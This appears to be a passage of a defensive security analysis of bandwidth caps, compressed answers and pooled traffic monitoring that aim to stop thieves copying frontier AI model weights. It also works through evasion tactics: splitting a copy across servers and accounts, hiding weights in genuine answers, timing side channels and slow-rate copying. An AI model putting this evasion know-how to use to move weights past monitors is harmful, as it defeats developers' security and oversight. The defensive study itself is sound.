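The proposal depends mainly on the ratio of output to model size, which outsiders can't observe for any single closed model. Google publishes company-wide totals that allow a rough test. According to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), customers' direct use of Google's models through its API (the interface that other companies' software connects to) rose from 10 billion to more than 16 billion tokens a minute in one quarter. eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) reported about 19 billion in May. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reported nearly 32 billion by late October, 40 percent more than three months earlier.

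At 32 billion tokens a minute, the models process 46 trillion tokens a day. Assuming that one token in ten belongs to an answer and the rest to prompts, they produce 4.6 trillion answer tokens a day. At that rate, Google's API customers receive the equivalent of Greenblatt's 8 billion books in about six months.

The table compares 180 days of this output with a model assumed to be 2 TB. The last column also assumes that the model a thief wants produces a tenth of the answers. Google's actual figures for both could be several times higher or lower.

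| Data per answer token | All API answers ÷ model size | One model's answers ÷ model size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes (plain text) | 1,660 | 166 |
| 1 bit | 52 | 5 |
| 0.1 bits | 5 | 0.5 |

Greenblatt predicted that lifetime output would be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model, and that holds under these assumptions. Output is smaller than the model only in the bottom right cell, which assumes the most optimistic compression, and even there only by a factor of two.

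The API totals also leave out Google's own products. In May, the API handled 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 0.8 quadrillion a month, while eWeek gave the total across all products as 3.2 quadrillion. A model that also serves search or the Gemini app may therefore have a much worse ratio. API use also roughly tripled in under a year, while the open models described earlier did not grow nearly as fast over a similar period.

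A lifetime limit on the whole company's output therefore looks too ambitious for a heavily used public model. A daily cap at each site still helps, because the thief is limited by one site's output rather than the company's total. The ratio is also far better for a model kept for internal research, which may have thousands of users instead of a billion.

### How compressing answers allows a tighter cap

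A cap has to be large enough for the genuine answers, so compressing them to half their size lets the operator halve the cap, which doubles the time a thief needs. Text compresses well because much of it is predictable. Arithmetic coding, the method Greenblatt proposed, uses a language model to estimate the probability of each possible next token and encodes likely tokens in fewer bits. A token with an estimated probability of 90 percent takes about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits.

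In Greenblatt's design, the strong model runs in an inner datacentre, and a weaker model, whose theft would matter little, runs both there and in an outer one. The procedure has four steps:

1. The outer datacentre receives the user's request, gives it a number and passes it inward.
2. The strong model writes the answer.
3. The inner datacentre compresses the answer using the weak model's predictions and sends the result out through the cap with the request's number.
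4. The outer datacentre makes the same predictions with its own copy of the weak model, recovers the full text and sends it to the user.

The full-sized text crosses only the outer boundary, where there are no valuable weights. The better the weak model predicts the strong one, the fewer bits have to cross the inner boundary. Greenblatt suggested training the two models to be more alike, as long as the answers stay nearly as good. Fabien Roger ran a small experiment for the proposal, in which weak models compressed the output of stronger ones to less than 1 bit per token. Reaching 0.1 bits per token seemed unlikely without further measures.

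Rinberg and colleagues tested compression on real conversations between people and chatbots. They report the ratio of compressed to original size, counting each uncompressed token as about 15 bits for the model they used as compressor. Gzip, a common compression program, reached a ratio of 0.77, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, reached 0.18. They then sorted conversations by topic and trained a small add-on to Mistral-7B for each of ten topics. With the correct add-on, the ratio fell to 0.09. In practice a service must guess the topic, and an automatic selector given only the user's prompt reached 0.10.

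The next table applies these ratios to the site in the earlier example, assuming that the site sends 20 billion answer tokens a day. The table leaves out spare capacity and message packaging and assumes that the thief can use the whole cap.

| Form of the answers | Bits per token | Cap needed per day | Days to copy 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 80 GB | 12.5 |
| Gzip | 11.6 | 29 GB | 35 |
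| Mistral-7B | 2.7 | 6.8 GB | 148 |
| Mistral-7B with selected add-on | 1.5 | 3.8 GB | 267 |
| Greenblatt's optimistic value | 0.1 | 0.25 GB | 4,000 |

The best practical lossless result in the table lengthens the time needed to copy the weights from under two weeks to almost nine months. That result is still fifteen times worse than the value Greenblatt hoped for. A developer could probably improve on it by training the compressor to imitate its own strong model, since Mistral-7B was not tailored to the models that generated these answers. The thief can also compress the weights, but they are generally harder to compress than text.

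A service can compress its answers further if it doesn't have to preserve their exact wording. Rinberg and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to solve competition mathematics problems and then restate each solution as briefly as possible. The rewrites were about a quarter of the original length. Arithmetic coding reduced them to 0.039 of the original size, compared with 0.073 for answers that were not rewritten. Choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites lowered this to 0.034. Selecting answers for compressibility changed their accuracy by only a few percentage points, but the researchers did not measure whether the explanations remained clear or complete.

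Their most extreme method sends only ten yes-or-no answers in place of text. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The large model answers them, and Haiku revises its work. The large model can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions, so only the answers have to cross the boundary, at one bit each. Those ten bits are between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full answer.

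On problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model could solve, ten bits from the larger model let Haiku solve 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Much of this improvement didn't depend on the ten bits. Haiku solved 19 percent of the school-level word problems when it answered its own questions, compared with 23 percent when the larger model answered them. On one set of competition problems, Haiku did better alone, solving 11 percent instead of 7. The larger model was also given the correct solution in this experiment, which it wouldn't have in real use. Increasing the number of questions to 100 improved results only slightly and inconsistently.

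The results therefore don't show that a gateway model with a ten-bit link can replace a strong model, and the researchers didn't test open-ended requests such as creative writing. They propose a layered system in which the most capable model gives only yes-or-no answers, less capable models have looser caps, and a small model writes the text that users see. That would suit a company willing to accept worse answers to protect its most capable model.

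Lossless compression also has practical problems. The sender and receiver must calculate exactly the same probabilities, but the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different chips or when it handles a different mix of requests. One small mismatch can make the rest of an answer unreadable. Packet headers can also take up more space than the compressed text. Greenblatt imagined sending ten tokens each for 128 users in one message, which is 128 bits of content at 0.1 bits per token, while the standard internet headers on a single packet take up at least 320 bits. Greenblatt therefore expected the developer to write its own protocol with less overhead for the link.

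### What developers and standards have adopted

In May 2025 Anthropic publicly described its caps on outbound traffic, calling them "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new measures, most of which follow established practice. If bandwidth use looks unusual, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expects to lower the limits eventually until even an attacker who has otherwise seriously compromised its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. It regards the caps as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary. It gave no figure for the caps, so outsiders can't calculate how much they would delay a theft.

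*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites Anthropic's controls as an example of strong guarantees, which is a stronger claim than the company made. Two of the five researchers behind the *Haiku to Opus* experiments work at Anthropic, so the company has at least some interest in tighter caps. But that paper presents compression as a possible application, not one already in use.

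*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed published requirement. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies to reach RAND's fifth security level by 2028 or 2029. The draft places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network that itself has no outside connections. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave an enclave, as a last barrier in case every other defence fails and nobody notices. The operator must still account for bandwidth, monitor traffic patterns and test whether data can get out.

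According to the draft, version 0.1, the approach works only if the model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the operator needs other controls. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the outputs by removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results before they leave, or moving programs that need large amounts of data into the enclave. The strong model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out.

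These rules suit the draft's main use case, a company whose AI systems do most of its research, so that the model is worth more internally than as a product. The protected network contains no publicly accessible systems, so the standard avoids the hardest case for caps on outbound traffic, a frontier model with hundreds of millions of users. It also leaves the limits to be set according to the size of the model and the expected attacker.

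There is only indirect evidence of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's positions. The draft thanks OpenAI's head of information security, a former Google DeepMind head of information security and several Anthropic employees, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse it.

In the forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, Dean considered fast outbound links the main hurdle to security level 3. By the formula, a cap below about 16.7 GB a day would keep a thief from copying 1,000 GB within Dean's two-month limit, even if the thief used all of it. In the compression example, one site would meet that target with Mistral-7B but not with gzip. A thief who controlled all ten sites would still finish in 27 days against the better of the two Mistral-7B set-ups, so by this measure separation between sites matters as much as the cap at each one.

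Dean expected companies in the United States and China to have enough reason to restrict these links in 2026. American companies would do so because their models had begun to speed up AI research, and Chinese companies mainly because they feared sabotage. In the scenario, China still steals the leading American model in early 2027, which prompts the company to move to level 4. Going from level 3 to level 5 then takes about a year, with the government treating it as a top priority. Frontier models in the forecast also grow until early 2027, then shrink as AI research makes them more efficient. A smaller model takes less time to copy under the same cap, so the cap would have to fall as well. These are assumptions in a scenario from April 2025, and Dean was highly uncertain about many of them.

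### Images, training links and administration

A picture or video contains far more data than a text answer, so a service that offers them may need a much higher cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested whether a speed limit could prevent a company from secretly training a model while still letting it serve users. They measured traffic between two machines, each with two GPUs, while the machines generated text, images and short videos. Traffic stayed below 1 MB/s for all three. Images produced the most, peaking at about 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds. Videos produced less traffic than images because they took so long to compute.

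A limit of 1 MB/s leaves a lot of room for theft. It allows 86 GB a day, more than the whole cap for one site in the earlier example. At 700 KB/s, a thousand such machines would send 60 TB a day, enough for thirty copies of a 2 TB model. The measurements imply about 1.4 MB per image, roughly the size of 350,000 tokens of plain text. The experiment therefore supports speed limits as a way to detect training, but it doesn't settle the objection for weight security.

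A better option is to run the language model and the image generator on separate servers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests limiting transfers between internal components as well as at the outer boundary. The language model only has to send the image generator a short description of each picture, so the servers that hold the language model's weights can keep a low cap. The image generator's own weights would have weaker protection, which matters less if they are less valuable. This arrangement doesn't work for a single model that produces text, images and sound itself.

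A cap is harder to apply when a model is trained across several sites, because at each step the sites exchange the adjustments they have calculated for every weight. These adjustments take up about as much space as the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put one such exchange for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, at 1.34 TB. In their own training tests, traffic between the two machines averaged 2 to 3 GB/s, fast enough to transfer a 2 TB model in 11 to 17 minutes.

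They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which each machine works alone for many steps, here 500, before exchanging results. It cut the total traffic for an 8-billion-parameter model from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The model's weights take up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so the reduced traffic still equalled about six copies. A cap of this kind can't be useful on a link between training sites unless the sites exchange results very rarely.

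An operator can treat the connected sites as one protected zone, have the link between them connect to nothing else, and cap only the traffic that leaves the zone. The link then becomes a target, and a break-in at either site exposes both. Thiergart and colleagues reject this arrangement for weights. Each of their enclaves must be in one building and may not connect directly to another over a network. Any data above the cap travels on encrypted physical media. They admit that this may make training across distant sites infeasible, and their only alternative, which is speculative, is for sites to exchange drives once a day. They also ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could withstand a state attacker, since the answer may change the requirement.

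In tests by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, loading a model onto the machines exceeded the 1 MB/s limit, even though normal use stayed below it. If a cap applies only to outbound traffic, an inference site can receive a new model freely, but the site that sends it must make an exception to the cap. That exception allows enough traffic to steal the model, so it needs the same approval and logging as any other full copy.

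Administrators also need to connect to the servers, install software and read logs. Greenblatt expected this traffic to be tiny. It probably is compared with 80 GB of plain text, but not compared with the 3.8 GB of compressed answers in the earlier table. The hypothetical inference group in the section on outbound traffic sent 2 GB of monitoring data and logs a day, which would use up more than half of a cap of that size. Keeping the full logs inside and sending out only alerts and summaries would solve most of this problem. Software updates mainly travel inward, so an outbound cap hardly affects them.

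### Side channels and physical removal

A cap counts the bytes in messages, but a compromised machine could also convey information through their timing. Such side channels are usually slow for sending something as large as a model. At one hidden bit per message and 1,000 messages a second, sending 2 TB would take about 500 years. At a million messages a second it would take six months, so a large service can't ignore the problem. Grouping answers into fewer messages and releasing them on a fixed schedule would reduce this leakage. Greenblatt thought operators could keep side channels negligible, but noted that this might require protecting the computers that run the outbound cable as well as the meters that measure its traffic.

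Greenblatt proposed splitting the cable's optical signal and feeding it to several independent meters. Some could come from unusual manufacturers, to reduce the risk that all the meters share a hidden flaw. Each meter needs no internet connection and can show its total on a screen that staff read. The cable should also be physically incapable of high speed, so that a thief who defeated every meter would still need a long time to send the weights out.

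A thief can avoid the network by carrying out a drive. Greenblatt proposed a building with thick walls, shielding against radio signals and a single entrance. Guards would search everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff would work in groups whose members watch one another. Greenblatt considered it a major success just to force attackers into physical theft, since a spy who must enter a guarded building takes far more risk than one working from another country. The 25 percent estimate for a strong guarantee excludes physical attacks.

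Strict caps can make physical theft easier in one respect. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers between enclaves go by drive, so people may routinely carry drives that hold complete models through the door. Encryption protects the data on a stolen drive only if the thief doesn't also get the key. The draft requires physical safeguards for these transfers and two-person approval for the most critical operations on protected models.

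An intruder who controls the inference servers may also not need to take the weights. They could run the model there without supervision and send out only its answers, which would easily fit under any workable cap. Greenblatt considered this much less harmful than losing the weights, because the developer can end it by regaining control of the servers, but still thought it could cause serious problems.

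## Does splitting a copy across servers and sites hide it?

Splitting a copy hides it from alarms that monitor each machine separately, but the same total amount of data still has to leave. An operator who adds up the traffic from all the machines can detect the theft much sooner than one who monitors each machine separately. How much sooner depends on how well the operator can predict ordinary traffic, because prediction errors shared by all the servers add up just as the stolen data does. Splitting also makes the theft harder, because the thief must control more machines and end up with a complete set of matching pieces.

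### Published advice on detecting small pieces

Chunked exfiltration means taking data out in many small pieces, spread over machines, accounts or time. The standard reference is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its entry *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017) describes attackers who send fixed-size pieces instead of whole files, or keep packets below a certain size, to avoid alarms based on transfer volume. It lists 21 groups, campaigns and programs as examples, with pieces ranging from 23 bytes to several megabytes. Microsoft's *Data transfer size limits*, an entry in a similar catalogue, describes the same method with pieces of different sizes.

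A thief who splits a 2 TB copy of the weights into 1 MB pieces has two million pieces to send. Sending them all in 60 days means sending one every 2.6 seconds on average.

A thief can also choose when to send. MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Transfer* (2017) covers attackers who send data only at certain times or intervals, which can help the traffic blend in with normal activity. Some of the programs it lists sent data every ten minutes, and others could send only during working hours.

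To detect a copy sent in small pieces, MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Data Transfer Size Limits and Chunked Exfiltration* (2025) recommends looking for outbound transfers of similar size at even intervals, and for programs that send data but don't normally use the network. The operator has to set the limits, such as how many transfers an hour are suspicious and how much two sizes can differ and still count as equal (the example is 5 percent). For timed transfers, MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Scheduled Transfer and Recurrent Exfiltration Patterns* (2025) recommends looking for the same script, user or destination at predictable times, after excluding approved backup servers and known jobs.

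This advice needs adapting for an inference server, which sends huge numbers of small messages to the same few gateways all day. Each chat answer leaves as a stream of similar fragments at short intervals, so a search for regularity would mostly find customers' answers. On a machine that does only one job, a better sign is a program using the network when it has no reason to. Searches for regularity also miss irregular pieces, and ATT&CK lists programs that can vary the size or timing of what they send. MITRE gives no figures for how often its recommended checks succeed. Counting total bytes avoids these weaknesses because it doesn't depend on the size or timing of the pieces.

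### Adding up the traffic from many servers

In an invented example, 100 servers each send an amount of data that varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 GB, independently of the others. A thief takes 20 GB a day. If the thief takes it all from one server, that server's traffic rises by 5 standard deviations on the first day. If the thief takes 0.2 GB from each server instead, each one's traffic rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little for an alarm on a single server's daily traffic to detect.

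Evidence does build up over time. The stolen amount grows in proportion to the number of days, while the random variation grows only with its square root, because high and low days partly cancel:

standard deviations = (daily theft ÷ daily standard deviation) × √days

For one server this is 0.05 × √days, which reaches 3 after 3,600 days. With pooled monitoring, the theft across all the servers is again 20 GB a day, but the standard deviation of the total is 40 GB rather than 400 GB because independent variations also cancel between servers. The result is 0.5 × √days, which reaches 3 after 36 days.

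Splitting a copy across sites works the same way as splitting it across servers. If the 100 servers are spread evenly over ten sites, a meter at each site's boundary gives an intermediate result.

| What the operator judges | Theft per day | Standard deviation per day | Days to reach 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each server alone | 0.2 GB | 4 GB | 3,600 |
| Each site alone | 2 GB | 12.6 GB | 360 |
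| All 100 servers together | 20 GB | 40 GB | 36 |

A company with several sites therefore has to combine their figures, which may be awkward if different teams or cloud providers run the sites. The pooled total needs only one number per server per day. It doesn't require detailed statistics on every flow, which *A Survey on Enterprise Network Security* (2023) warns are not always practical to collect and analyse in a large, busy network.

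At 20 GB a day, the thief has 720 GB by day 36 and would finish a 2 TB copy on day 100. Pooling doesn't guarantee an alarm on day 36, since chance is as likely to lower the total as to raise it. If the alarm threshold is 3 standard deviations, the total has an even chance of being above it on that day and about a 98 percent chance on day 100, when the expected result is 5 standard deviations. The operator doesn't know when a theft began, so it makes sense to keep running totals over several periods. If the variation follows a bell curve, a 36-day total checked every day would give a false alarm roughly once in ten years.

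Pooling data volumes across servers is a poor way to find a theft from one machine. Taking 20 GB from a single server raises that server's volume by 5 standard deviations but raises the total by only 0.5, so the operator needs alarms on each server as well as on the total.

A thief may also split a copy for speed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights at the same time, too fast for anyone to intervene. Each server's share of a 2 TB model would be 200 MB, which a 1 Gbit/s connection can send in under two seconds. A running total over weeks is too slow to stop this, but a cap at the boundary helps because it limits all the machines together.

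### When all the servers are busy on the same day

The figure of 36 days assumes that the servers vary independently, but they serve the same customers and tend to be busy at the same times. Suppose that, on top of its own variation, every server's traffic rises and falls with demand by a shared amount, with a standard deviation of 1 GB. This hardly matters for one server, whose standard deviation goes from 4 GB to 4.1 GB. In the total, however, the shared part doesn't cancel, so 100 servers contribute 100 GB:

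√(40² + 100²) ≈ 108 GB

Reaching 3 standard deviations now takes about 260 days instead of 36, and the thief would have finished the 2 TB copy long before then. Even that estimate assumes that one day's demand doesn't affect the next. If demand stays high for months, waiting longer helps much less.

An operator who overlooks the shared part will also get far more false alarms. If the threshold stays at 720 GB of excess traffic in 36 days, about 13 percent of harmless periods would exceed it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes large swings in the load on inference servers as a key challenge for this kind of monitoring, because they could hide an attacker's activity.

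Defenders can reduce this problem by predicting the effect of demand and subtracting it before adding up the servers. If the prediction removes 90 percent of each shared swing, detection time falls from 260 days to 38. If it removes half, detection time falls to 92 days. Matching traffic to the request log works better because it also removes most of each server's own variation. If the errors are independent across servers and have the 0.3 GB standard deviation used earlier for that method, the total stolen data would stand out by almost 7 standard deviations on the first day.

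Another approach is to infer from the traffic data what the servers have in common. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004) describes how Lakhina, Crovella and Diot did this for two large backbone networks, one commercial and one academic. They looked for sudden changes in the traffic between one entry point and one exit point, using only the byte counts on the links in between. A surge that was obvious in the traffic between the two points could be almost invisible on a link that also carried other traffic. Each network had more than 40 links, but three or four shared patterns explained most of the variation across all of them. After separating out those patterns, the researchers consistently found the largest surges, with very few false alarms.

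This method is less suitable for detecting a slow theft. Most of the anomalies in their data lasted less than ten minutes, and the method begins by subtracting each link's average for the week, which would hide a theft that ran at a constant rate all week. A theft divided equally among all the servers is also a shared pattern, so an operator who subtracts everything the servers have in common may hide it too. It is safer to subtract a prediction based on an independent measure of demand, such as the number of requests the gateway admitted.

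### Ker's work on payloads spread over many carriers

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in steganography, the practice of hiding data inside harmless-looking files such as photographs. *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Ker, 2006) examines how a sender should divide a secret message among many pictures, and how an inspector should combine weak evidence from all of them. The pictures correspond to the servers in the example above, and the message to the stolen weights.

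In Ker's model, the sender hides data in a fraction *r* of the pictures and fills a proportion *p* of the capacity of each. The total is fixed, so *r* × *p* must equal a constant, *B*. The sender can fill a few pictures completely or put a little in every one. The inspector has a detector that estimates, with some error, how full each picture is, and must decide whether the batch contains any hidden data.

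The best choice for the sender depends on how the inspector combines the estimates. Ker compared three ways:

- **Counting the pictures with a positive estimate.** The sender should fill as few pictures as possible, because a full picture adds no more to the count than one that contains only a trace.
- **Averaging the estimates.** The division makes no difference, since the average depends only on the total.
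- **Comparing how well "nothing hidden" and "something hidden" explain the whole set of estimates** (a likelihood ratio test). The sender should spread a very small message thinly but concentrate a larger one.

Ker was surprised that concentrating the message was so often the better choice. That result depends on the inspector using only a pooled test. Ker notes that counting the pictures that look completely full would expose a sender who fills a few.

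The first two results also apply to the servers. Adding up traffic is a form of averaging, so the pooled total reveals the theft after 36 days whether the thief uses one server or all of them. If the operator instead counts how many of the 100 servers are above their normal level, an evenly split theft raises the expected count from 50 to 52 a day, and the accumulated excess reaches 3 standard deviations after about 57 days. Counting is slower, but one server with an extreme day can't distort the result. Counting would take around 900 days to reveal a theft from a single server.

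Ker tested the methods on 14,000 photographs, simulating tens of millions of attempts at hiding and detection. When the message took up 0.1 percent of the total capacity, pooling 100 pictures gave no useful evidence and pooling 1,000 gave poor reliability, but reliability improved rapidly with more pictures. The amount a sender could hide at a fixed risk of detection grew more slowly than the number of pictures, in many cases only in proportion to the square root of that number.

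The detector made large errors on these photographs so often that, by Ker's formula, averaging 100 estimates would reduce the typical error by a factor of about 6 instead of the usual 10. Server traffic with frequent extreme days could have the same effect on a pooled total, which is another reason to keep a count beside it.

A small constant error is worse, because it looks exactly like a message spread evenly over every picture. On some types of picture, Ker's detector overestimated the hidden content by 0.5 percent of capacity or more. An error of 0.5 percent would not matter when judging a single picture, but it is 50 times the size of the smallest message in the tests, and it made the pooled methods produce many false alarms.

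The equivalent for a datacentre is a baseline set slightly too low. If a software change makes every server send 0.2 GB a day more than the operator expects, the pooled total rises as much as it would in the theft. In the earlier example of matching traffic to requests, a modest change in message packaging raised one group's expected traffic by 0.8 GB a day, four times the 0.2 GB here.

Ker found that calibrating the detector on the right type of picture solved the problem, but the inspector may not know the type. For servers, this suggests measuring the baseline again after each software change, on machines the operator has good reason to trust. Ker also considered subtracting the largest plausible error, but this makes small messages undetectable. Another option was to estimate the error from the batch itself, which still reveals a message concentrated in a few pictures but misses one spread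 over all of them. Removing everything the servers have in common would likewise miss a copy spread over all of them.

A later paper, *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025), studies a sender who tests each picture with a detector and puts most of the message in the pictures it reacts to least. In earlier experiments of this kind, with batches of up to 16,000 pictures, the amount a sender could hide at a constant risk of detection grew as the number of pictures to the power of 0.85. A hundred times as many pictures could hold about 50 times as much, because the detector barely reacted to data hidden in some of them. The advantage shrank when the sender and the inspector used different detectors, regardless of whose was better.

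For a datacentre operator, this suggests that a few badly monitored servers can undo much of the benefit of pooling, and that keeping the details of the monitoring secret helps. The comparison with pictures is only approximate, because Ker's sender already owns all the pictures and can freely use more of them, while a thief has to break into every additional server.

### The cost of more footholds

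A foothold is a machine or account that an intruder controls. Each one requires a break-in or a stolen login, and each can give the intruder away through a crash, a routine inspection or an administrator who notices something odd. If each foothold has an independent chance *q* of discovery during the operation, the chance that the defender finds at least one of *n* is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The table combines this with the 100-server example, taking *q* as 1 percent and leaving out the shared swing in demand. All the inputs are invented.

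| Servers the thief uses | Theft per server per day | Days to 3 standard deviations, judged singly | Days to 3 standard deviations, pooled | Chance that at least one foothold is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 GB | 1 | 36 | 1 percent |
| 5 | 4 GB | 9 | 36 | 5 percent |
| 25 | 0.8 GB | 225 | 36 | 22 percent |
| 100 | 0.2 GB | 3,600 | 36 | 63 percent |

If the operator checks each server separately, the thief gains a lot by using 25 servers, because copying 2 TB takes only 100 days. Going from 25 to 100 servers brings little benefit and almost triples the risk of discovery. If the operator also monitors the servers' combined traffic, extra servers still help the thief avoid the alarms on single machines, but they don't delay the alarm on combined traffic at all.

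In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), a post on his TaoSecurity blog, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich argued that an incident becomes more likely to be noticed as it spreads to more systems, provided the defender has enough visibility into them. He called this the intruder's dilemma. Greenblatt made a similar argument in the Redwood Research proposal for upload limits. An attacker who hides weights in genuine answers would have to tamper with a large share of those answers for a long time, which might be hard to do unnoticed even after compromising every computer involved.

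The results depend heavily on the assumed 1 percent chance of finding each foothold. With 100 footholds, a chance of 0.1 percent each gives the defender only a 10 percent chance of finding at least one, while 5 percent each gives more than 99 percent. The results depend just as much on the assumption that these chances are independent. An intruder who enters all 100 servers through one stolen administrator account faces something closer to a single risk than 100 separate ones. But once the defender finds that account on one server, its logins lead to the other 99.

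Customer accounts are easier for a thief to obtain than servers. *Aggressive Compression* considers a thief who receives the weights through as many as 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users. Its calculation keeps the daily chance of detection the same however many accounts the thief uses, which the researchers list as a limitation. If each account independently had a one in 100,000 chance of being discovered, the defender would have an 86 percent chance of finding at least one of the 200,000. But a fake account reveals much less than a compromised server, and a large service probably closes many fake accounts for other reasons.

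### Incomplete and mismatched copies

A thief who takes less data is harder to detect, but taking less also helps the defender, as TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) points out. This applies strongly to weights because text passes through a model's layers in turn, so a gap in one layer can affect every answer. *Aggressive Compression* assumes that a partial copy is far less useful than a full one, but does not measure the difference. A partial copy probably keeps some of its usefulness. More training might repair a small gap, and in a model built from many experts, a missing expert affects only the tokens that would have used it.

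Losing a foothold partway through leaves such a gap. With 100 footholds and a 1 percent chance of losing each, the thief has a 37 percent chance of keeping them all. The thief can fetch the missing piece from another server that holds the same weights, but must work out what is missing and then take more from the remaining machines. Taking every piece twice would protect against losses, but it means moving 4 TB instead of 2 TB, which takes 200 days at 20 GB a day. Doubling the rate to 40 GB a day would halve that time, but the pooled total would then reach 3 standard deviations after 9 days instead of 36.

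A model update can set the thief back more than losing a foothold, because it affects every piece the thief has yet to collect. Suppose the developer replaces the 2 TB model after 60 days. At 20 GB a day, the thief has 1.2 TB of the old version, and pieces of a newly trained model won't complete it. But the copying can continue if the thief can still reach an old checkpoint in storage, so the developer should promptly delete or lock away retired versions. A defender also shouldn't count on a minor update to stop the theft, because it may change most weights so little that a mixture of old and new pieces still works.

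Regularly reshuffling the model's internal units would make pieces copied at different times mismatched, even if the model had not been updated. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed this defence in 2023, and Greenblatt later took it up. *Aggressive Compression* examined a version of it, found that an attacker could convert pieces from different intervals back into a common arrangement, and concluded that the defence is insufficient alone. In a test on one layer of a small model, only tens of training steps were needed to restore the model's performance. Recovering all the layers together was much harder.

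They also tried adding noise to the weights, which made the conversion nearly 50 percent less accurate but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, by 6 percent. A skilled attacker could filter out such simple noise. Even without noise, the attacker has to run the conversion on the compromised servers before sending each piece, which uses computing time that the operator can account for.

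## Does copying more slowly lower the chance of discovery?

Copying more slowly lowers the chance of discovery up to a point and then raises it. A smaller daily theft is harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic, but it keeps the intruder inside the system for longer, and each extra day is another on which an audit, a crash or a suspicious colleague may expose the operation. The total risk is lowest at an intermediate speed. Even at that speed, the thief can have a poor chance of success if the model is large and the defender adds up evidence over many days. To avoid triggering an alarm based on that accumulated evidence, a thief needs four times as long to copy a model twice the size.

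### Three speeds of copying

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* divides copies into three groups by speed. The fastest, such as a copy of 2 TB in three minutes over a 100 Gbit/s link, finish before a person can intervene. Intermediate copies take days or weeks, which gives a security team time to investigate and cut the intruder off. The slowest take months or years, and the model may have lost its value before the thief has all of it.

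The boundaries between these groups depend on the defender. A two-day copy is too fast for a team that needs three days to act on an alert. With a cap of 80 GB a day, the three-minute copy would take at least 25 days. At the slow end, a copy that takes six months is worth less if the developer releases a better model after three months.

The same paper points out that any working detection scheme forces the thief either to risk being caught or to copy too slowly for the scheme to detect. The defender therefore doesn't need to catch every leak. For example, if a scheme misses anything below 5 GB a day and the model stays valuable for a year, a thief who stays below that level gets at most about 1.8 TB, slightly less than the full 2 TB.

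### A constant daily chance of discovery

The simplest calculation treats discovery as a daily lottery with fixed odds. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* uses two formulas:

days needed (T) = model size ÷ amount copied per day

chance of success = (1 − p)^T

The daily discovery rate, p, is the chance that the defender finds an undiscovered intrusion on a given day. The paper's example is a model similar to GPT-4, with an assumed 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so its weights take up 3.6 TB. The thief uses 200,000 customer accounts to receive the weights, which are hidden in a tenth of the data that the service sends to those accounts. If each account receives ten pages of text and one image a day, the thief gets 30.6 GB of the weights a day and needs 118 days to copy them all.

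| Daily discovery rate | Average time to discovery if the intruder never left | Chance of completing a 118-day copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 days | 89 percent |
| 1 percent | 100 days | 31 percent |
| 5 percent | 20 days | 0.2 percent |

The researchers assume 0.1 percent and call the value "highly situational". Measured dwell times, covered in the next section, give some idea of whether it is realistic.

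They also consider services that send more or less data to each user. The next table uses their inputs and a daily discovery rate of 0.1 percent. It leaves out compression of the weights, which would shorten the time every copy takes.

| What each account receives per day | Stolen data per day | Time needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 16 years | 0.2 percent |
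| Text and one image | 30.6 GB | 118 days | 89 percent |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 6 days | 99 percent |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9 percent |

In this model, a thief always does best by copying as fast as possible, because speed shortens the time exposed to discovery without raising the daily risk. A thief who takes 23 TB a day faces the same daily risk as one who takes 0.6 GB. The researchers justify the low daily risk by assuming that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low, but their formula doesn't link activity to risk.

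### A discovery rate that rises with speed

One way to repair the gap is to split the daily discovery rate into two parts:

daily discovery rate = h₀ + k × r^b

The background rate, h₀, covers discovery by means unrelated to traffic, such as a routine inspection or a tip from a colleague. The second part depends on r, the number of gigabytes the thief copies per day. The constant k represents how sensitive the monitoring is, and the exponent b determines how steeply the risk rises with copying speed.

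A copy of M gigabytes takes M ÷ r days. Multiplying the daily rate by the number of days gives the total risk score for the whole copy:

total = M × h₀ ÷ r + M × k × r^(b − 1)

chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−total)

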